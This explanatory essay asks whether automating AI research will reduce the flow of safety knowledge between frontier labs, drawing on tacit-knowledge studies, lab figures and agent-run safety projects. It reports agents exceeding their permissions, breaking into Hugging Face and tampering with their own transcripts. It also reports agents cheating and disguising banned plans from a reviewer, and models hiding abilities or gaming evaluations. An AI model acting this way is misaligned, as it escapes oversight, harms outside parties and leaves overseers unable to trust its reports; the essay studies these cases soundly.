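# Will Automating AI Research Reduce the Spread of Safety Knowledge Between Labs?

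## What safety knowledge is and how it travels between AI labs

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each has to learn how to make its models safe, and learns part of this from the others. Researchers take their experience with them when they change employers, labs publish papers, and several labs let the same outside testers examine their models. Economists call it a knowledge spillover when a firm gains knowledge without paying whoever produced it, and much of the safety knowledge that moves between labs spreads this way.

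People carry a good deal of safety knowledge between labs, in their heads or in conversation. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research inside these companies, so fewer people may come to hold that knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would still reach the other labs that need it. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that AI systems improving their own successors could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. Researchers have measured very little of this directly, so much of the debate rests on reasoning and comparisons with other industries.

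### Three kinds of safety knowledge

Safety knowledge is what a lab knows about making AI systems safe: alignment techniques, lessons from incidents, and evaluation know-how. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) similarly categorizes what labs could share, separating incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) from alignment methods and evaluation metrics.

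Alignment techniques are ways of training a model to behave as its developers intend. One example is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Researchers measure how well the strong model does under this supervision as a share of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project on this problem. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of AI agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", and another lab considering the method would badly need to know that, and preferably why.

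A lesson from an incident is what a lab concludes after something has gone wrong. Anthropic uses its model Claude to check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. When staff used the same reviewer to look back at past incidents on claude.ai, the public chat site, they found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. Those were ordinary software failures, but other incidents involve how the AI itself behaves. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

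Evaluation know-how is practical skill in testing a model so that the result shows what it can and will do. A large part of it is elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability. Testers rewrite the prompt, give the model tools such as a command line, have it produce many answers and pick the best, or build a scaffold, a program that steers the model through repeated attempts. Elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, according to research cited in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A tester without this skill can therefore run a sensible test on a dangerous model and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

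This has happened in milder forms. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. Its experiments tested which elicitation techniques could uncover an ability that a model had been deliberately trained to hide behind a password. Skill at elicitation also goes out of date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a procedure that worked on last year's model may give misleading results on this year's.

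### Written and tacit knowledge

Written knowledge is recorded in papers, code, logs or other documents that people can use without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down or cannot fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

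Collins's case came from physics. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an extraordinarily long time once set in motion. Physicists elsewhere wanted such a material for gravitational-wave detectors but could not reproduce the result. Part of the skill was hanging the crystal so that its support absorbed no energy. The Russians' techniques included using a Chinese silk thread lubricated with pig grease, and Collins judged the exact method too subtle to describe. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but they still did not get a high reading. He returned the next summer, and they got one in June 1999 after another week's work. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

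Collins sorted what passes between scientists on such visits into five kinds. Scientists conceal some tricks on purpose, or leave them out because a journal has no room. Sometimes the two sides attend to different variables, and neither thinks to mention the one that matters. People can convey some things only by pointing at them or demonstrating them. Some habits matter without the scientist realising it, and people exercise some skills, such as speaking their native language, without knowing how. A lab that decided to be completely open could release its concealed tricks right away, but it would have much more trouble sharing the rest.

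All three kinds of safety knowledge have a written part and a tacit part. For weak-to-strong supervision, researchers can write down the method, the code and the scores. It is harder to write down how to judge whether a result will hold up in a full-sized model. Anthropic says people are still better than Claude at knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. After an incident, engineers can write up the timeline, the cause and the fix. They may also remember what the problem looked like before anyone recognised it and which wrong explanations they spent time on, but they can easily leave this out of the write-up.

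Testers openly acknowledge that some of their knowledge is tacit. AISI has a written checklist for elicitation, covering baselines, pilot studies, prompts and tools, but calls the work "part science, part craft" and relies on its staff's evolving norms for the more intuitive parts. METR (2024) warns that its guidelines are informed guesses based on "qualitative experience". Company safety frameworks can be even less informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on elicitation because its framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as methods without showing that they were sufficient.

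The line between tacit and written knowledge moves over time. As scientists come to understand a procedure, they can describe habits they had not noticed, or someone builds an instrument that does the delicate part. Collins also suggested an easy way to improve scientific papers, which is to report how many trials it took to make the experiment work and how hard it remains to repeat. Unwritten knowledge matters for AI agents too. In a case from *PRAXIS* (2026), a coding agent lacked a convention that appeared nowhere in the task or the code it could read. It submitted a well-formed program that failed every test, and nothing it could see indicated that anything was missing.

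### The channels

Safety knowledge can get from one lab to another by seven routes.

- Staff move. A researcher who joins a rival brings tacit knowledge that no document holds, within whatever limits contracts and trade-secret law set.
- Researchers at different labs talk informally, at conferences or with former colleagues. They can ask the question that a paper leaves open.
- Labs publish papers, blog posts and system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires a list of the elicitation methods used, since the same model can score very differently under different ones.
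- Labs release models and tools. A rival can probe a released model directly: in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models. Test software that anyone can download passes on a procedure ready to run.
- Outside evaluators work with several labs. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, though what its staff learn at one company they may not be free to repeat at the next.
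- Labs report to authorities. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list incident-reporting duties in the European Union, in California (within 15 days) and in New York (within 72 hours). Such a report informs a rival only if the authority passes something on.
- Competitors exchange sensitive safety or security information under agreed rules through an information-sharing body, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum.

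A lab's willingness to share safety knowledge also depends on the content. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a company that discovers a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse and may benefit from warning its rivals, so that they reduce the risk too. Methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share. This makes it harder to share evaluation know-how, because the skills used to expose a danger can also help someone produce it.

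### Research automation and internal deployment

Research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development that people did before. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A lab can automate a little of this work, such as by asking a model to suggest hypotheses, or hand all of it to teams of AI systems.

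Anthropic says its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then began copying in short snippets written by chatbots. In 2025 they started using coding agents that could edit whole files, and agents now also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation, and Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours. The company would normally expect that to take two or three days.

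Automation has reached safety research too. In the weak-to-strong project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind as anticipating a point at which AI performs "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". Automation may also reduce contact between colleagues. One Anthropic employee said work used to be a "gift economy of small favors" and called each favour now asked of Claude a lost bid for human collaboration. This is one person's impression of contact within one company, but tacit knowledge depends on that kind of contact.

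Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. It comes first partly because a lab can use a model as soon as it works, while a release has to wait for further tests and safeguards. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. Stix and colleagues describe two incentives that could lengthen this delay. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour a frontier lab has, so a model able to do their work may be worth more to the lab if it is used internally than if it is sold. Keeping the best model internal also denies competitors both the use of it and information about it. Stix and colleagues think it likely that a growing number of systems will only ever be used internally.

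A model used inside a lab can differ considerably from the one customers see. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Staff can also keep modifying such a system without settling on a release version that outsiders could study. It gets no customer complaints or independent analyses, so if it misbehaves, only the lab's own staff can learn from it until they tell someone else.

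### When knowledge has spread

Safety knowledge has spread when a second lab can use it. A document alone may not make that possible, as when physicists spent years failing to repeat the Moscow measurements. A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is public. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Another lab can read the conclusions but may be unable to check them or build on them. Unredacted test results can have the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a claim about a model's capabilities, given without the elicitation method, is really a claim about one test set-up.

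The question is whether automating research will make each frontier lab less able to use what the others learn about safety. Three things could happen.

Automation might reduce the spread of safety knowledge between labs, either because fewer people would hold it or because labs would release less of it. A second lab would then have to rediscover what its rival already knew, possibly by having the same accident.

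Labs might share as much safety knowledge as before, but too late for it to be useful. Anthropic estimates that the length of task models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. If a lesson took a year to reach another lab, to pick an illustrative delay, it would come from models that managed tasks an eighth as long as those the receiving lab's models now handle. Precautions worked out for an agent that runs for an hour may not suit one that runs all day. A delay that did no harm when research moved at human speed could therefore make a lesson useless when research moves faster.

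Automation might also change which kinds of knowledge labs share. AI systems leave extensive logs and records of their reasoning, which Chan and colleagues think could make their work easier to audit than the equivalent human work. Labs might then exchange more logs, scores and finished tools, and less of the judgment that people used to gain by doing the research themselves. These outcomes can also occur together. For example, labs might share test scores freely but share lessons from incidents late or never. A count of published papers would show a fall in volume but not a delay, and it could keep rising even if only one company knew which results to trust.

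## The case that automation will cut the flow

The argument that automation will reduce the spread of safety knowledge between labs has four premises. Fewer people will do the research. Those who remain will understand less of it. Labs will keep their strongest models and methods internal and show them to fewer of their own staff. Research will also move faster, so any delay in sharing will do more harm.

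Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole. Its parts come from people writing mostly about other questions, such as whether humans can still oversee the research inside a single lab. One premise can also be false while the others are true. For example, if labs stop publishing but keep all their researchers, staff who change jobs could still take what they know to other labs.

### How far automation has gone

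In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the code not credited to Claude includes files that other software generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

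A more direct measure of research is the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to figures from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* People were still more closely involved in about three quarters of the work in August.

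OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI estimates its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Google has given a vaguer account. Chan, Winter and colleagues quote its statement, from METR's *Frontier risk report* of May 2026, that it uses AI to differing degrees in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration".

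It is harder to say how much more research this produces. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) tried to convert the code figure into research output. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and their code output rises by a factor of M, then under one standard economic formula their total output rises by a factor of M^β. If they spent half their time coding, that factor is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that AI speeds up only coding. Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true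 figure was somewhat lower.

Chan, Winter and colleagues note that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. But in some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### Fewer people do the research

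All of these figures measure work, but a lab can automate most of its work without employing fewer people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation could motivate companies to cut the number of human researchers. A professor quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) goes further. The professor expects that once AI systems can run complete research cycles, humans will become the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

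But when research gets cheaper, a company may want more of it. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, and that they use Claude for work nobody would otherwise have done. A lab in that position, with competitors close behind, might well hire more people. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers and could keep doing so as long as human judgment remains scarce.

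The premise is easier to defend if it is about how many people work on each result. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Someone who had spent four years on those errors would know a great deal about why they kept happening, and a few colleagues probably would too. Supervising an AI for a much shorter time is unlikely to teach anyone as much. Anthropic says each of its engineers and researchers now steers far more work than before, so a lab could keep all its staff and still have only one or two people familiar with a given piece of research.

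### Those who remain understand less of it

Chan, Padarath and colleagues give several reasons why researchers might come to understand their work less well. Researchers who no longer write the code or run the experiments could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors. An AI's results might be hard to follow, for example because they use unfamiliar mathematics. And when research moves faster, people have less time to examine it closely.

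Some Anthropic staff already describe something like this. One said in 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The company also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. A few people's impressions and one company's account of its own work cannot establish how common the problem is. Asking staff to explain particular results would provide better evidence.

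STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rule is evidence that the organisers are worried, but it doesn't measure how many authors could not explain their papers. Computer scientists can check many proofs by machine, even when nobody follows the reasoning. Safety techniques seldom come with a check like that, so another lab would depend more on someone who could explain when a technique works and when it fails.

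One of two good replies to this premise is that programmers have stopped learning the low-level details of their work before, without much harm. Chan, Padarath and colleagues compare AI research tools to higher-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software than they could in assembly, the low-level code close to what the machine runs. Few programmers now need to know what happens at that level. However, the comparison depends on reliability. The programs that translate high-level code into machine instructions rarely make mistakes, while AI agents still sometimes misreport their own work.

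The other reply is that people may be keeping the most useful part, which is the judgment about what to do next. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged which choice was better. Anthropic's best model in April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If people keep this sort of judgment, a researcher who moves to a rival could still say which results to trust, even if they hadn't written any of the code.

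AI agents' logs could help someone reconstruct work that nobody followed at the time, but researchers who change jobs have to leave those logs with their old employer.

### What this would do to the movement of people

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the number of staff and their understanding combine. The number of people who could explain a given result and who move to a rival in a year is:

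yearly movers = research staff × yearly rate of moves to rivals × share of staff who understand the result

Suppose a lab has 400 research staff, 8% of them join rivals each year, and 5% of them understand a particular safety result well enough to explain it. On average, 400 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 1.6 people a year would take that understanding to a rival. If automation cuts the staff to 200 and the share who understand the result to 1%, and staff move at the same rate, the average falls to 200 × 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.16 people a year.

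If people decide independently whether to move, the chance that at least one person who could explain the result moves within a year is about 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of such movers in that year. With automation, the chance falls from about 80% to about 15%. Before automation, a rival would wait about seven and a half months on average for such a person to arrive, and afterwards it would wait more than six years.

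Most of this fall comes from the loss of understanding. If the lab halved its staff but 5% of them still understood the result, the chance would be about 55%. If it kept all 400 but only 1% understood, the chance would be about 27%. To get back to 1.6 movers a year who understand the result, an implausible 80% of the 200 remaining staff would have to join rivals annually. In this example, only two people understand the result after automation, compared with 20 before, and a company could probably afford to pay two people enough to stay.

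The calculation covers a single result, and an automated lab would presumably produce more results. If it produced ten times as many, its departing staff would carry as many explanations in total as they did before. That total matters if the receiving lab benefits from whatever safety knowledge it gets. But if a rival needs one particular result, such as how to stop a specific kind of misbehaviour, its chance of learning it from departing staff is still only 15% in a year, though it might work the result out for itself.

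### Labs keep their strongest models and methods inside

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere, and asked whether labs would release models that could speed up AI research considerably. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal and four expected labs to release them publicly. The other six gave mixed answers, such as that companies would differ. Seventeen of the 25 made a looser prediction, that labs or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

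The most common reason interviewees gave for not releasing a model that can automate AI research was that it would help competitors, which came up in 12 interviews. People in 10 interviews cited limited computing power, since a lab cannot use the same chips to serve customers and to run its own research. One former frontier lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. People in six interviews mentioned security or the danger of capabilities spreading. A PhD student expected labs to hold back their largest models and sell cheaper ones derived from them, partly because rivals can train their own models to imitate the outputs of any model they can use.

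Participants in ten interviews, however, cited the need for money as a reason labs might release such systems. A startup founder said labs have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and so must show investors growing revenue. Participants in seven interviews thought governments might step in to stop labs from keeping the systems to themselves. Others pointed out that insiders leak and companies like to boast. These pressures may push labs to release something, but a lab could satisfy its investors by selling a weaker version.

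The study is small. The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) took part. They found ten of the 25 through their own contacts and participants' recommendations, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews show what some well-informed people expected in 2025, not what labs have done since.

More recent evidence also shows a gap between internal and public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up in progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. He writes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the internal models contradict this reading. An outsider who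 could test only released models would therefore have misjudged the pace of progress.

METR had a similar advantage when it reviewed Anthropic's own risk report, because it had a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data from the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

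There is much less evidence that labs will also restrict access more tightly among their own staff. The reasons for withholding a model from rivals also apply inside a company, since each employee who knows a valuable method could leak it or take it to a new job. Chan, Winter and colleagues worry that people with privileged or secret access to frontier systems could threaten institutions, but they do not measure how many employees have such access. For now, this part of the premise is mostly an inference from the labs' incentives.

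A lab can also keep a model internal and still publish what it learned about making it safe. That would work well for a training technique that other labs can try on their own models, but it is harder when the lesson comes from running a system that nobody else has. In the Hugging Face incident, as Chan, Winter and colleagues describe it, OpenAI had assigned hacking tests to roughly 1,200 internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, then broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A lab that had never run so many capable agents at once might not have thought to look for this behavior. In this case the victim was an outside company, so people beyond OpenAI had a reason to investigate.

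### Faster progress makes any delay cost more

METR has made the most detailed estimate of how much one lab has sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models.

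If research moves at three times its old pace, slightly above METR's range, a lesson that takes 12 months to reach another lab arrives after as much progress as used to take 36 months.

| Pace compared with before | Progress during a 12-month delay, in months at the old pace | Delay that would let only 12 such months pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (METR, with other labs' models) | 17 | 8.6 months |
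| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 24 | 6 months |
| 3 times (illustration) | 36 | 4 months |
| 10 times (a scenario from Chan, Winter and colleagues) | 120 | about 5 weeks |

The tenfold case depends on whether progress accelerates after AI has taken over all AI research. Better AI then adds to the research workforce, but new improvements become harder to find. Economists summarise the balance between these two effects in a number, r. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

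The pace of AI progress has probably increased, but it would be rash to assume that it will keep doubling. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and frontier training runs can take three months or more, however quickly an AI thinks of the next experiment. Some of the recent acceleration may also have little to do with automated research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the top score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, well before Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures and no sign of it in the fourth.

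The delay might also shrink. Agents could write up a result the day it comes in, and another lab's agents could try to reproduce it that night. That would shorten the technical part of the delay, but managers and lawyers would still have to decide whether to share the result. Chan, Padarath and colleagues similarly note that institutions in general may not respond faster as AI speeds up. They also suspect that safety research is harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because it is harder to measure whether a system has become safer. If so, a lab might face new problems sooner while its own researchers took nearly as long as before to solve them, and it would need its rivals' results more.

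Some lessons go out of date faster than others, though. A warning that supposedly isolated agents may find ways to communicate could be useful for years, while advice on how much computing power to allow a particular model during a test could be worthless by the time the next model comes out. The delay calculation applies best to lessons that depend on what current models can do, and evaluation know-how contains many of them.

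### What would test the argument

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking research automation. They designed the metrics to follow AI progress and human oversight, but several could also test the premises of this argument.

| Premise | Metric | What would support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people do the research | Number and seniority of AI researchers at each company | Headcount falls while research output holds steady or rises |
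| Those who remain understand less | How researchers divide their time, and how often AI-produced work has defects | People spend less time on hands-on work and reviewers miss more defects |
| Labs keep their strongest models inside | How companies divide their computing power | A growing share goes to running models for internal research |
| Progress is faster | Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | The amount needed falls more steeply each year |

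Some of these metrics would be fairly easy to collect, since outsiders can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. A company would need tracking software to find out how its researchers spend their time, and that raises privacy problems. The compute metric is a weak test because a lab can use its best model heavily for research and also sell it.

None of the 14 tracks whether a safety lesson reaches another lab, or how many people at the first lab could explain it. The mover calculation depends heavily on that last number, which would not take much work to estimate. A lab could pick a few recent safety results at random and ask a sample of its researchers to explain each one to a colleague from another team, including when they would expect it to fail. Repeating this every six months would show whether understanding was falling as automation increased.

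## The case that the flow will continue or grow

Even if few people at a lab can explain its safety results, other labs may still get what they need. AI agents write down more of their work than people do, and a rival's agents might reproduce a result from a short description. Outside researchers can study public models and publish what they find. And if research becomes cheap enough, a lab can work out on its own what another lab already knows.

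The best evidence for this view comes from two Anthropic projects in which AI agents did safety research. Both used problems where a computer can score progress automatically, so the results show what agents can do under favourable conditions.

### Agents leave written records

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the April 2026 project in which agents recovered 97% of a performance gap and two human researchers recovered 23%. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion, and the main task was to judge which of two chat replies people preferred. Suppose the weak model scored 60% and the strong model scored 80% when trained on correct answers, a gap of 20 points. The researchers' method would then score about 65%, and the agents' about 79%.

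The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days on the problem. Each copy worked in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and started from a different research direction. The copies posted findings to a shared forum, uploaded code to a shared store and sent predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

Researchers usually publish what worked and leave out what failed. Wen and colleagues point out that agents, by default, record every negative result and every setting that didn't work. Collins wanted scientists to report how many trials an experiment had taken, and anyone with an agent's log could count them.

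Agents also depend on writing more than people do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used teams of five agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in small open models. Each agent started a fresh session for every new method and relied on a memory file to know what it had already tried. Before training a model, it wrote a short paper that described the method's motivation, data and training set-up and cited at least five references. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. The agents wrote 1,601 of these papers.

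Agents could use what other agents wrote. When agents working on sycophancy lost access to the shared forum, they achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement instead of 23.3%. Without a survey of earlier research, the figure fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each number comes from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if agents on one team can learn from a forum, another lab's agents presumably could too.

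AI tools also give people a reason to write more down. *Building AI Research Fleets* (2025) advises research organisations to invest in documentation because the tools help most when they have plenty of context. A lab that follows this advice for its own benefit would also have much of its tacit knowledge in a form it could share with other labs.

A lab that has complete logs of its agents' work won't necessarily release them. Wen and colleagues suggest that such logs would make good training data for future automated researchers, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep them private. The team released its code, test environment, datasets and baseline methods, but did not mention the agents' full logs in its announcement. Another lab can run the same contest, but without the logs it may have to repeat many of the failures.

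The length of the record is probably a smaller obstacle. The transcripts in the follow-up were too long for even an AI monitor to read at once, so it worked through them in pieces. Another lab could have its own agents do the same. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of letting agents find each other's results, and the best was to give every agent a full local copy of the results. Agents browsing it came across useful findings they would not have known to search for. If the same is true between companies, labs would gain most from exchanging whole archives, which are probably what they are least willing to share.

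Some of the records would also be misleading. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Most had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. The team found the cheating by scanning full transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. A lab that received only the short papers would have had much more trouble spotting it.

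### Publishing automated results in bulk

A company that wants to publish automated research can do so on a large scale. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They came from a model the company had not released. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

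OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public repository with rules for revising and citing them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. But other people still have to check the papers and learn from them.

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean checks the theorem in the code, so someone still has to confirm that it is the theorem in the paper. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and noted, in a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem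 in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. They are a small share of the total, but readers who want to build on the results also have to understand them. If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, reading them all would take almost 14 years.

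Constantin also reports that an independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI asked AI labs to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result and to stop testing hard problems on private models. The group warned of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

Mathematical results are relatively easy to publish. Readers can check a proof without using the model that found it, and the proof probably does little to help a rival build better AI. But other researchers may be unable to check a safety result about an unreleased model without access to that model, and the details could show competitors how the lab trains its systems.

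### Rebuilding a result from a description

Another lab might need only a short public description, not the full record, if its agents can fill in missing details by experiment.

Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. Before the main work began, four agents read the research literature and wrote a short recipe for each method they found. When agents later tried to reduce sycophancy, 98% of the methods they tried followed an approach published in 2023. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research and gave each idea to a new group of agents. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully, filling in any missing details, before trying to improve it.

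However, neither project tested whether agents could reproduce the results of a rival lab's published safety method. That would be a better test, especially if they saw only the public description and the original lab compared the agents' results with its own unpublished ones.

Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. The method estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be correct, relying partly on the strong model's preferences. Their best version improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On the production data, the model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. The team suspects that it measured those preferences too crudely, because it asked the model to choose between A and B without reasoning first.

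These researchers had the code and had run the original project, but the method still did not work in the new setting. A rival with a one-page description would have less information. It would most need to know when the method fails, and a description written before the production test could not have included that.

### Safety research outside the labs

Outsiders can do some of this work themselves. Both projects used publicly available Claude models as researchers and ran most of their experiments on small models that anyone can download. The weak-to-strong project cost about $18,000. In the follow-up, each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, so a team of five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips for training. Many university groups could afford that, and they generally want to publish.

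They can also study fairly capable models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

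Other tests give different lags. For hacking and other cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's estimate was four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *how far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on the private questions, so the longer figure may be closer to the true lag.

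A short lag helps outside safety research. If a troubling behaviour appears only in models above a certain capability level, outsiders should be able to download a model at that level within months, examine its internal workings and try to train the behaviour away.

But Epoch AI's estimate does not measure whether safety methods spread. An open model could match a closed one on every test in the index and still refuse far fewer dangerous requests. Its developer could have reached that score without learning anything about how the other company made its model safe.

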